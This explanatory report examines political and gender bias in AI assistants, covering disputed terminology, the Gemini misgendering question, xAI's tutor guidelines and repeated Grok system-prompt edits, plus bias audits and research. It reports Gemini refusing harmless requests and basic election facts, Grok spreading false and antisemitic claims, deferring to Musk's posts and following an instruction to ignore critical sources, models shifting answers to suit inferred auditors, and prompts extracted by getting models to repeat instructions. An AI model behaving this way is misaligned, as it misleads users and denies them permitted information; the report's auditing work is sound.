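An assistant can avoid loaded language on most subjects by choosing a more neutral word, but the available terms for discussing gender are often associated with one side of the debate.

| What the words refer to | Common among supporters of trans rights | Common among gender-critical and conservative writers | Other options |
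|---|---|---|---|
| A trans woman's sex | Assigned male at birth | Biological male | Birth-registered male |
| Women who aren't trans | Cisgender women | Women | Other women |
| Blockers, hormones and surgery | Gender-affirming care | Sex-change treatment | Medical transition |
| Calling a trans woman "he" | Misgendering | Using the correct pronoun | Using a pronoun she rejects |

"Assigned at birth" seems to have come from the care of intersex infants, whose sex doctors did have to decide. Gender-critical writers object that a midwife observes a baby's sex, and almost always gets it right, so "assigned" makes a fact sound like a decision. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, advises journalists against "biologically male" and prefers "assigned". People who favor "assigned" hear "biological male" as a way of denying that someone is a woman, and add that hormones are part of biology too.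 People who use "biological male" reply that medicine and sport need a plain name for sex.

Cass wrote "birth-registered", which is about as neutral as any of the choices, but the phrase is unfamiliar and can look evasive. Even the last row of the table has a problem, because "a pronoun she rejects" already uses the pronoun "she".

An assistant could copy the user's vocabulary. This is polite, but users on opposing sides then get differently worded answers, each of which sounds friendly to their own side. The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) required that the factual parts of an answer stay the same however the question is phrased. A user who asks about "biological males in girls' races" should therefore get the same running times as one who asks about "trans girls' right to play", whatever terms the assistant uses.

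Naming the characteristic that matters often helps. In sport, "people who have been through male puberty" is more exact and less partisan than the usual terms. But when health services wrote to "people with a cervix" to include trans men, they annoyed many women who felt that the word "women" had disappeared.

Assistants also reveal assumptions about gender when nobody has raised the subject. In another example from the February 2025 text, a user asks what to discuss with their nurse before a procedure, and the assistant breaks the rule if it calls the nurse "her". Most readers would accept the rule here without seeing it as a position on gender, but some of them would find it ideological if the assistant applied the same caution to every person in every story.

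### Misgendering and nuclear war

In February 2024, a user of X asked Google's Gemini whether it would be right to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a trans woman, to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini said no. It then called the question complex and described misgendering as a form of discrimination, according to The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024). *Google AI*, in the conservative magazine The New American, includes a longer version of the response. In that version, Gemini acknowledged that some people might feel misgendering was justified in this case but concluded that there was no right or wrong answer.

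Musk called Gemini's reply insane. Jenner agreed, and The Siasat Daily's *Gemini AI at heart of every Google product is extremely alarming* reports that she would definitely prefer being misgendered to a nuclear apocalypse. Days earlier, Gemini had drawn racially diverse soldiers for Hitler's army. Fortune (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable".

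Grok, Musk's own chatbot, also said no when the security expert Robert Graham asked it the same question, adding that "It's never acceptable to intentionally misgender someone." The Daily Dot (2024) reported that other users got longer answers with the same conclusion. ChatGPT had made a similar mistake in 2023, when it said that nobody should utter a racial slur even to prevent a nuclear war.

All these models probably answered this way because they had learned in post-training to treat certain acts as always wrong, and had seen few examples in which something worse was at stake. If so, the answers reflect a rule applied without weighing the consequences more than a considered view about trans people. Conservative critics could fairly reply that choosing which acts to treat as always wrong was itself political.

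According to TechYes, OpenAI took the episode into account when it revised the Model Spec in February 2025. In the October 2025 version, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war and demands a one-word answer. OpenAI accepts only "Yes". It marks as violations both "No" and a longer reply that contains Gemini's exact words, "There is no easy answer, as there are many factors to consider".

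The example sits under a heading about giving a clear answer even if it may offend some people. It settles very little about gender, since someone who thinks misgendering is a serious wrong can still say yes. Musk predicted in 2024 that Google would make the bias less obvious without removing it. He has a point about method, because companies can train models on a famous question, and the right answer then reveals little about how a model handles unpublicised ones.

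### What xAI told its tutors

xAI had its own version of the question. In February 2025 Business Insider described internal documents and interviews with seven current and former workers at the company. xAI employs people it calls tutors, who rate and correct Grok's answers. Their training material included a question about whether misgendering or nuclear war would do humanity more harm. The approved answer says that misgendering can be "hurtful and disrespectful" but that the scale of harm is very different. OpenAI and xAI thus wanted the same verdict, and xAI's version spent more words on the feelings of trans people.

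In late 2024, xAI began a project on what it called political neutrality. Tutors had to challenge Grok on subjects such as feminism, socialism and gender identity, then refine its replies. They also had to watch for creeping political correctness, such as Grok using terms like "LGBTQ+" unprompted. In its general training document, xAI warned tutors about "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and told them that Grok should not bring up racism, Islamophobia or antisemitism unless a user did.

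The same document banned moralising, preaching and judging. It told tutors that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but also should not claim that both sides have merit when they don't. These two rules conflict on the question "Is a trans woman a woman?" unless someone has already decided whether both sides have merit.

A worked example about race suggests how xAI expected tutors to judge replies. Asked whether people can be racist against white people, Grok said yes, then added "However" and a passage on systemic racism. xAI rated the reply a violation because the answer should have remained "a hard yes". On the border crisis, it faulted Grok for leaving out the government's critics. Both corrections moved Grok to the right, although the first called for fewer perspectives and the second for more. But xAI also praised a reply that called the "one-drop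 rule", under which a single African ancestor made someone black, antiquated and overly simplistic.

Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to put right-wing beliefs first, and one called the product "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another, who had done similar work before, thought it "very normal". xAI didn't respond to questions. The documents are good evidence of what xAI asked for, but they don't show how much the tutors' work changed Grok.

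Grok's answers on trans people changed over the years. In December 2023, PinkNews ran a headline, listed by Transgender Map, about Grok proving Musk wrong on the subject. The reply about Jenner came two months later. On 14 October 2025, an X user asked whether gender-affirming care for minors is child abuse, and Grok answered yes.

EDGE Media Network's *X's AI Chatbot Grok Sparks Outrage* quotes a reply from Grok that mixes factual, legal and moral claims: that irreversible surgery or puberty blockers for children constitute child abuse, that minors can't fully consent, and that evidence shows "high rates of regret". The reply ended by recommending therapy over "mutilation", a loaded word. Whether something is abuse is a legal and moral judgment, and what a minor can consent to depends on both law and ethics. Only the claim about regret is simply factual, and existing studies don't support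 it. In a 2024 study, about 4% of 220 young people who had taken blockers or hormones expressed regret. The participants were mostly adolescents whose families had supported them since childhood, and regret can take years to appear, so the long-term rate is unknown.

Musk had just posted that doctors who provide such care were "modern-day Mengeles". Grok may have been copying him, but a single public reply isn't enough to tell whether the cause was his posts, a system prompt, training or the wording of the question.

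EDGE, which writes for LGBTQ readers, answers Grok by citing the American associations that support access and stating that puberty blockers are reversible. It reports that LGBTQ advocates fear such replies will worsen the bullying and barriers to healthcare that trans youth already face. That concern doesn't depend on who is right about the medicine. But EDGE describes a medical consensus without mentioning the reviews in England or Sweden, and "reversible" is too simple, given the open questions about bone and brain development. A gender-critical reader could fault EDGE for the same kind of omission that an LGBTQ reader would find in Grok's answer.

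### What researchers have tested

Most research on gender identity and language models looks at how models portray trans and non-binary people, rather than at the political questions. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) first wrote four requests for short stories, about buying a car, going through college, applying for jobs, and a person's experiences in general. They wrote each request for "a person", "a man", "a woman" and "a non-binary person", and ran each of the 16 versions ten times in February 2024 on the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5 at the time.

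ChatGPT mostly named the non-binary characters Alex, Taylor or Jordan. Their problems tended to come from their identity, and misgendering came up 13 times. In one story, the car's ability to meet diverse needs reflected Jordan's "fluid identity". The men's problems were mainly about work. ChatGPT used "resilience" to describe almost everyone, but more often for women (27 times) than for non-binary characters (21). When asked only for "a person", it made the character a woman in 22 stories and a man in 15.

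Gaba and colleagues then showed a selection of the stories to 25 people in interviews of about an hour. Nine participants were non-binary or trans, eight were cisgender women and eight were cisgender men. Many of the non-binary and trans participants found the non-binary stories condescending. One said they turned a person into "an object of struggle". Another worried that readers might conclude that trans people are overly sensitive, which is close to what conservative critics dislike about such writing. Several women and men also thought the stories focused too much on identity, though two men saw nothing wrong with them.

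Before and after the interview, participants rated their trust in language models' performance (competence and reliability) and morality (ethics, openness and good intentions). Men gave higher ratings than the other groups on both. Non-binary and trans participants trusted the models' performance more than women did, but trusted their morality about as little as women did. Ratings fell after the interviews, most among people who started with moderate knowledge of AI bias.

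Discussing bias for an hour could lower anyone's ratings, and participants may have sensed what interested the interviewers. Gaba and colleagues accept that they can't say what caused the fall in ratings. They had no comparison group that discussed something else, and with eight or nine people in each gender group, the differences between groups might not hold up in a larger study. The interviews are more useful for showing that a reply can avoid insults, use the right pronouns and still offend the people it is meant to include.

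In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) at the University of Oxford tested 16 openly available models, ranging from 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a Llama model with 70 billion. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and recorded the probability of endings including "a man", "a woman", "transgender" and "nonbinary".

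The researchers compared two sentences by subtracting the logarithm of one probability from that of the other. If a model gives "a woman" a probability of 8% after a mention of oestrogen and 2% after a mention of testosterone, the difference is log(0.08) − log(0.02), or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. A difference of zero would mean that the hormone had no effect. A related score compares conventional pairings of sex and gender with unconventional ones. Every model favoured the conventional pairings, and larger models did so more strongly, with scores from 0.42 for the smallest model to 3.22 for Mixtral, the second largest.

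No model ever ranked a term such as "nonbinary" above both "a man" and "a woman". Some gave such terms a lower probability than random nouns like "windscreen". Hafner and colleagues also tested 110 illnesses as endings to openings such as "The person who is transgender has", and found that the models linked trans and non-binary people with mental illnesses more than with physical ones. They worry that a medical tool built on such a model could mistake a physical complaint for a psychological one.

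The medical worry should concern people on either side, but whether the finding about sex and gender shows a harm depends on one's view of gender. Hafner and colleagues start from the philosopher Judith Butler's view that language helps to construct gender, so they count a tight link between "uterus" and "woman" as a harm, while a gender-critical reader would call it accurate. A program that predicts text would also be expected to make this link, since most people with a uterus call themselves women. The audit tested models that complete sentences, not chat assistants, so its results describe what companies start from when they build assistants, not what ChatGPT tells a user.

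*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry et al., 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. When asked directly, the models showed no bias and said that trans and cisgender patients deserve equal treatment. Hirsch and colleagues then asked them to attach positive and negative words to "transgender" or "cisgender". The bias score is the share of words attached to "transgender" that are negative, plus the share attached to "cisgender" that are positive, minus 1. Zero means no bias, and if both shares were 70%, the score would be 0.4. In most categories, including appearance, risk and truthfulness, the scores showed a bias against trans people.

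In another test, the models had to give a medical appointment to one of two invented patients, one trans and one cisgender. The OpenAI and Google models tended to favour the trans patient for HIV tests and mental health care, and most of the seven models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology. The gap narrowed but didn't close when the researchers gave both patients equally urgent symptoms. The task somewhat exaggerates the problem, since the models had to choose and at first had little information besides the patients' identity. Even so, the results suggest that training a model to speak appropriately about trans people doesn't ensure that it treats them equally in a task that doesn't mention fairness.

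Two 2026 papers test newer models on related problems, but neither tests how the models answer questions about sport or puberty blockers. In *ProText*, Bowler (2026) built a set of long texts for checking whether models misgender people when they summarise or rewrite. Both models she tested were especially likely to do so when the original gave no clear sign of someone's gender. In one comparison from *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a significant gender difference, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 did not. Results for one company's model, or even for one version, therefore can't be assumed to apply to others.

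*I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ, in August and September 2026 about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Some LGBTQ participants thought chatbots might be less biased against them than the people they knew offline. But trans participants felt much less positive about chatbots than the other participants did, and LGBTQ participants' worries included bias, flattery and privacy. An assistant that agreed with everything a questioning teenager said might seem unbiased to the teenager, but that same agreement would alarm many parents.

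## Can a policy change what an assistant states as fact?

A policy can change what an assistant states as fact even without a rule about facts, because rules about tone, balance or trustworthy sources also affect which facts reach the user. The best-documented cases involve xAI, which edited Grok's system prompt repeatedly in 2025 and published some of the text. Researchers have also found that a prompt asking for more evidence can make a model less accurate.

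### Five routes from a rule to a fact

Suppose a user asks whether fraud changed the result of the 2020 US presidential election. Courts, recounts and Trump's own attorney general found no fraud on that scale, so the answer is no. A company's rule could keep the user from learning this in at least five ways. The table lists them from the easiest for users to notice to the hardest.

| Route | A rule that could cause it | What the user reads |
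|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Stay out of partisan politics | "I can't discuss elections" |
| Stating something false | Don't shy away from unpopular claims | "Yes, fraud decided it" |
| Hedging a settled point | Always present both sides | "People disagree about whether it did" |
| Choosing sources | Treat the mainstream media as biased | A summary of what partisan websites say |
| Omitting | Be brief and don't lecture | A list of fraud convictions, without the tiny number of votes involved |

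Users who are refused an answer can't tell from their own chat whether the assistant refuses other people too. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems and randomly varied the user's politics. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, while Google's Gemma refused everyone.

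A false statement can fool a reader who doesn't know the subject, but it is specific enough to look up. A hedge sounds like honest modesty, so only someone who already knows the evidence will object to it. Users can spot biased sourcing only if the assistant shows its sources and they know which better ones are missing. When the assistant omits a fact, the reader has no claim to look up.

This order is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and users may be worse at catching plain errors than it implies. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans check news headlines with a chatbot. Trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when the chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by about the same amount when the chatbot wrongly called it false.

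### February 2025: sources on Musk and Trump

In February 2025, xAI's system prompt for its new Grok 3 model included an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. VentureBeat reported that an X user known as Wyatt Walls had shared screenshots of the instruction. Grok had previously named Musk when people asked who spread the most misinformation on X. The instruction excluded the sources that would support such an answer, so Grok could mislead users even if it described every remaining source accurately.

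Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said he wished the employee had asked for confirmation first. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. xAI withdrew the instruction after users found it.

The evidence that Grok's answers changed is weak because it consists mostly of screenshots. The instruction also wasn't very effective, since Walls still got Grok to criticise both men.

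### May 2025: "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* lists a video of a cat drinking water and a question about SpongeBob SquarePants among those posts. "White genocide" refers to an alleged campaign to exterminate white South Africans, which a South African court had dismissed as imaginary that February.

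xAI said that someone had modified the system prompt without authorisation, in violation of its internal policies and "core values". It didn't name the person or release the text. Asked about it, Grok said it had instructions to accept the narrative as real and to raise it even when the query was unrelated. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that Grok is not a reliable reporter, because language models often make things up. If Grok's account was right, it followed only half of the instruction, since some of its replies raised the subject and then called the claim disputed.

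xAI responded by adding checks to its code review, promising constant monitoring, and publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were then two of the only major AI companies to make their prompts public.

The newly published text described Grok as "extremely skeptical", a rule about attitude that can easily affect what it states as fact. The same week, Grok said it was sceptical that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, a figure historians have established from extensive records. Grok's account on X later attributed the reply to the unauthorised edit. The instruction to be sceptical seems at least as plausible a cause, because a model has no obvious way to identify which well-supported claims the company wants it to doubt.

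### July 2025: media bias and "politically incorrect" claims

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. PolitiFact reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added two lines to Grok's published prompt, telling it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated.

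Users soon noticed a difference. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply in which Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI began deleting the posts, and TechYes reported that the "politically incorrect" line disappeared from GitHub that evening.

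xAI apologised a few days later. It said an outdated instruction had slipped into the prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* describes the replacement prompt, which told Grok not to repeat the consensus uncritically, to rely on what it already knew and valued, and to treat both the media and X as biased. The fix therefore kept the distrust of journalists and extended it to Grok's other main source.

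The software developer Simon Willison noticed that part of the text xAI blamed, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", was missing from the history of the company's published prompts. xAI updated that history by hand. People who had spent the week blaming the two published lines may have been reading incomplete instructions.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

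xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, and users found that the new model sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a contested question. When one asked for a one-word verdict on Israel and the Palestinians, Grok looked up Musk's posts on the subject.

Nobody has found an instruction that told Grok to do this. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. Something similar happened when users asked Grok for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's posts, and falsely answered "MechaHitler".

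xAI fixed both problems by adding rules. It told Grok to base its replies on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

### What the Grok incidents can prove

These incidents are natural experiments, because outsiders could compare Grok's replies before and after a change that no researcher had made. But xAI rarely changed only one thing at a time. It released the new model a day after the antisemitic posts. Other conditions also varied. The posts on X that Grok draws on changed from hour to hour, and many more people tried to provoke it after each story broke. Most of the evidence consists of replies that people shared because they found them shocking.

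The New York Times avoided some of these problems by testing Grok with the system prompts that xAI had published at different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains that reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through the API. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

One question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok wouldn't answer without "neutral statistics". In June, the public version on X said that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support and that prompted Musk's complaint. With the 6 July prompt, Grok said that data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. Deaths and incidents are different measures, so the June and July answers don't strictly contradict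 each other. But a user who asked in all three months would have gotten a different impression each time.

By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A business version without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

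This is good evidence that a few lines of text can change what an assistant says within days, including some of its factual claims. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because the Times measured political direction and most political survey questions ask for opinions. The reporters also couldn't rerun instructions that xAI never published, such as the May edit.

The incidents also don't show which line of the prompt caused the antisemitic posts. On 15 July, xAI went back to an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers, apparently without a similar episode. That suggests the line allowing such answers wasn't enough by itself to cause the posts, but xAI was by then using the prompt with a different model.

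### xAI's prompts since 2025

xAI's public collection of prompts has outlasted the scandal that created it. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* still listed it in May 2026, with templates for the chat assistant and the bot on X. What users can't verify is that the published text is the whole text.

The same doubt arose in October 2026, when the research studio Convovo used APIs to ask Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races. It asked about each race three times, with web search on, and demanded one name. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers noticed additional hidden instructions in some of the Grok requests. The Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) says that when the models named a major-party candidate, Grok picked the Republican 952 times out of 1,038 and GPT picked the Democrat 1,082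 times out of 1,111. Both models refused more than a fifth of the time.

Grok seems much more likely to pick a candidate when it can search the web. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. In a larger follow-up with search off, it refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, but Convovo had also added the candidates' names and parties to the question, so search may not explain all of the change. The results also don't show that the conservative sources caused the Republican picks, because Grok wrote its own search queries, which may have favored those sources.

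Users of the two chat apps wouldn't have seen any of this, since both apps refused the same question. OpenAI likewise responded that the API test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

xAI also makes choices about sources in Grokipedia, its online encyclopedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that it had many more citations than Wikipedia but much looser standards for them, most notably in articles on elected officials and controversial topics. Some of the citations were to conversations with Grok.

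### Gemini's images and election refusals in 2024

A well-meant rule can cause factual errors. In a well-known case from February 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Google explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people, so that not every doctor would be a white man, but had failed to account for requests where a range would be wrong. The rule is harmless for "a doctor" but produces false history for "a German soldier in 1943".

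Google also said the model had become far more cautious than intended and was refusing some harmless requests. The company stopped Gemini from generating any images of people that month. It brought the feature back in August 2024 with a new image model, at first for paying customers, but Gemini still declined requests for photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

In 2024, Google had Gemini refuse election questions in the United States, India and other countries that were voting, and direct users to Google Search instead. The policy prevented mistakes about candidates, but it also blocked simple facts. In March 2025, TechCrunch found that Gemini still sometimes declined to name the sitting US president and vice president, months after competitors had started answering such questions.

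Gemini's current behaviour on elections is harder to establish. Google says Gemini gives several perspectives by default, which implies that it should answer most political questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as any model in Anthropic's 2025 comparison of even-handedness. But that comparison tested the model, and the app can have its own filters. Gemma, which refused every user on abortion in Timoneda's test, is a separate family of downloadable models, so that result may not apply to Gemini.

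Questioning the consumer product is a better way to find out. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue gave default consumer models from six developers, including Google, 15 ordinary voter questions, plus five prompts per state about past controversies or disputed claims. An assistant that answered the ordinary questions but declined the others would be following a much narrower rule than Google's in 2024.

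### Controlled tests of prompts and accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight strategies through the prompt, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, or presenting plenty of facts and evidence. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

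The prompt that asked for facts made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. The accuracy of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% under the other prompts to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. GPT-4o also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the facts prompt, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. At those rates, a typical conversation would contain about two inaccurate claims under the other prompts and nine or ten under the facts prompt.

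Hackenburg and colleagues don't establish why this happens. A model that has to keep supplying evidence for one side may run out of good evidence. When they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with the standard facts prompt. So a rule's wording can be a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. But every model in the experiment was trying to persuade someone, and an assistant answering an ordinary question might not show the same drop in accuracy.

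He and colleagues came closer to testing a political rule. They gave GPT-5.1 either a left-leaning persona with outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, or a right-leaning persona with outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both versions had to begin with a verdict on the headline and cite a fact-checking site where possible. The left-leaning version correctly judged 88% to 91% of true headlines and 90% to 91% of false ones, compared with 80% to 86% and 85% to 91% for the right-leaning version.

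These differences are modest, considering how heavily the researchers had slanted the chatbots. The fact-checking sites probably helped. A conservative critic could object that fact-checkers had also supplied the false headlines and some of the true ones, so the scoring favoured a chatbot whose sources tend to agree with them. The researchers changed the persona and the sources together, so they can't tell which one mattered. They also had no neutral version for comparison, so they can't tell whether either slant made GPT-5.1 less accurate than usual.

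Timoneda's results are more reassuring about settled questions. Five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism, whatever the user's politics. However, a user's politics influences a system much less than an instruction from the company does.

A cleaner experiment would score one current model's answers to several hundred factual questions, once with a neutral prompt and once with a single line added, such as xAI's on media bias. This would be cheap to run and more useful than collecting more screenshots.

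### Could an outsider check OpenAI's promise?

OpenAI's promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT would rule out an instruction like xAI's in February 2025. But the promise covers only system messages, so OpenAI could keep it and still slant answers through training, search or filters. It also doesn't cover accidental slant. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product, which also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

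The simplest check would be to read ChatGPT's system prompt. *System Prompts Leaks*, an online collection, includes what it presents as the complete system message for GPT-5.3 Instant. People usually obtain such texts by getting a model to repeat its instructions, so lines may be missing or invented. Finding no political instruction in a leaked prompt is therefore weak evidence, at best, that the actual prompt has none.

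Outsiders can also monitor the answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that needs no access to the prompt:

1. Ask the assistant a fixed set of questions several times each, and save the answers.
2. Repeat the questions later, and convert both batches into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
3. Average each batch and measure how similar the two averages are.
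4. Shuffle the answers between the batches many times. If the shuffled batches are almost always more similar than the real ones, something has changed.

The test was tried on Grok 4 with xAI's published prompt and a version edited to favour a conservative Christian worldview. It detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in the 13 comparisons where the prompt stayed the same. It also worked well on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, even when the added instruction told the model to let a conspiracy theory influence its answers without mentioning the theory.

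The test is too sensitive and not specific enough for checking OpenAI's promise. A typing error in the prompt can trigger it, and a routine model update presumably would too. It shows that the answers changed, but not whether they became less objective. With the usual 5% threshold, someone who monitored 20 topics every week would also expect about one false alarm a week. The test would miss a slant that was there from the first day, because the answers would not have changed.

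*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models adjust their answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking, so an audit should resemble ordinary use.

Even a clearly false or one-sided answer doesn't show why the model gave it. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek's model called allegations of human rights violations against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, unfounded and politically motivated. The UN human rights office had concluded in 2022 that China may have committed crimes against humanity in its treatment of Uyghurs. DeepSeek might have trained the model to give this answer, or the model might have learned it from Chinese text.

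Someone independent would have to see the real prompt to check the promise directly. *AISPA* (2026) proposes that developers submit their system prompts to outside auditors, who would review them before launch and keep them confidential. Confidentiality would answer the objection that publishing a prompt helps people get around it. But a review before launch would have missed xAI's May 2025 edit to a product already in use. The auditors would also need a log of every later change.

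## Does the slant come from the policy or from the training?

Most of the evidence suggests that assistants lean left because of their training, though people who complain about the lean often blame the companies' rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for neutrality in their published rules. Base models, which are trained on bulk text without any post-training, already lean slightly left on most measures. Post-training usually strengthens the lean when a model has to pick a side, but it also teaches the model to set out several sides when it doesn't have to pick one.

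For post-training, a company may collect thousands of example replies to teach a model to be helpful, and those replies can carry a political slant that nobody chose or noticed. So even solid evidence that post-training adds a slant would be weak evidence that the company wanted one as a matter of policy.

### Five possible causes

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training text: the web holds more left-leaning than right-leaning writing | Base models already lean left, and different companies' models lean alike |
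| Raters: the people who score replies prefer left-leaning ones | The lean grows when a model learns from ratings, and changes with the raters |
| Truthfulness: the evidence favours the left on some disputed facts | Training on plain facts moves a model left, mainly on questions that evidence can settle |
| Harmlessness: avoiding harm and discrimination is closer to left-wing morality | The lean grows with harmlessness training, especially on subjects such as minority rights |
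| Deliberate rules: companies write a lean into their instructions | Base models have no lean, and assistants differ in line with their makers' rules |

These causes overlap. Raters who dislike insults to minorities, for example, would produce much the same lean as a harmlessness rule.

### What the training text contributes

The most direct way to test the first explanation is to read the training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pre-training text had a clear lean, but within that share, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. They could get post-training data for only one model, OLMo 3. That data contained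 less political text, but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was higher, at 6.3 to one in the example replies and 4.5 to one in the pairs of better and worse replies.

The researchers then compared the data with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Across eight policy areas, the average correlation between the data's stance and the models' stance was 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before post-training.

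That number is less decisive than it looks, because the collections of bulk text all favour much the same policies. Their stances correlate at 0.96 on average, so a model's answers would match almost any of them, including ones it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues accept that they have shown a correlation, not a cause.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, compared base models with chat models on four measures. Base models leaned left in the party phrases they used, the policies they recommended and their tone about public figures, but much less than chat models did. On the fourth measure, standard political quizzes, base models scored near the centre. Rozado warns that base models often produce incoherent text, which could hide a lean or create a false one.

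Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, started from a 2023 finding by Santurkar and others that base models leaned further right and moved left during fine-tuning. The newer comparisons also show a move left, but they mostly place base models slightly left of centre to begin with.

Two papers from 2026 find that post-training hardly changes the slant. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well models predict the words of different parties. Their measure, perplexity, is higher when a model gives the words in a text lower probabilities. A speech has a perplexity of 8, for example, if the model gives every word a probability of one in eight. They tested five models before and after post-training. For speeches from the European Parliament, the parties'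 scores before and after were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99).

They also ranked party families by how well the models predicted their manifestos, on a scale from 0 to 4 where a fair model would give every family 2. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave social democrats 3.3, conservatives 2.4, parties further left 2.1, liberals 1.8 and nationalists 0.4. Tuning barely changed these scores. The ranking looks more like a preference for large mainstream parties than a left lean. A model can also find a manifesto predictable without agreeing with it, so the study is weak evidence on whether tuning changes a model's opinions.

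The other paper, *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), put eight models through role-play scenarios on subjects such as unions and sanctuary cities. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), Alibaba's Qwen scored 25.7 as a base model and 26.1 after tuning. But the graders gave a deliberately balanced reply 15.5, so much of the apparent lean may come from them. The model labelled "base" may also have already been trained on some conversations, since it could sustain a four-stage role-play.

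### What post-training adds

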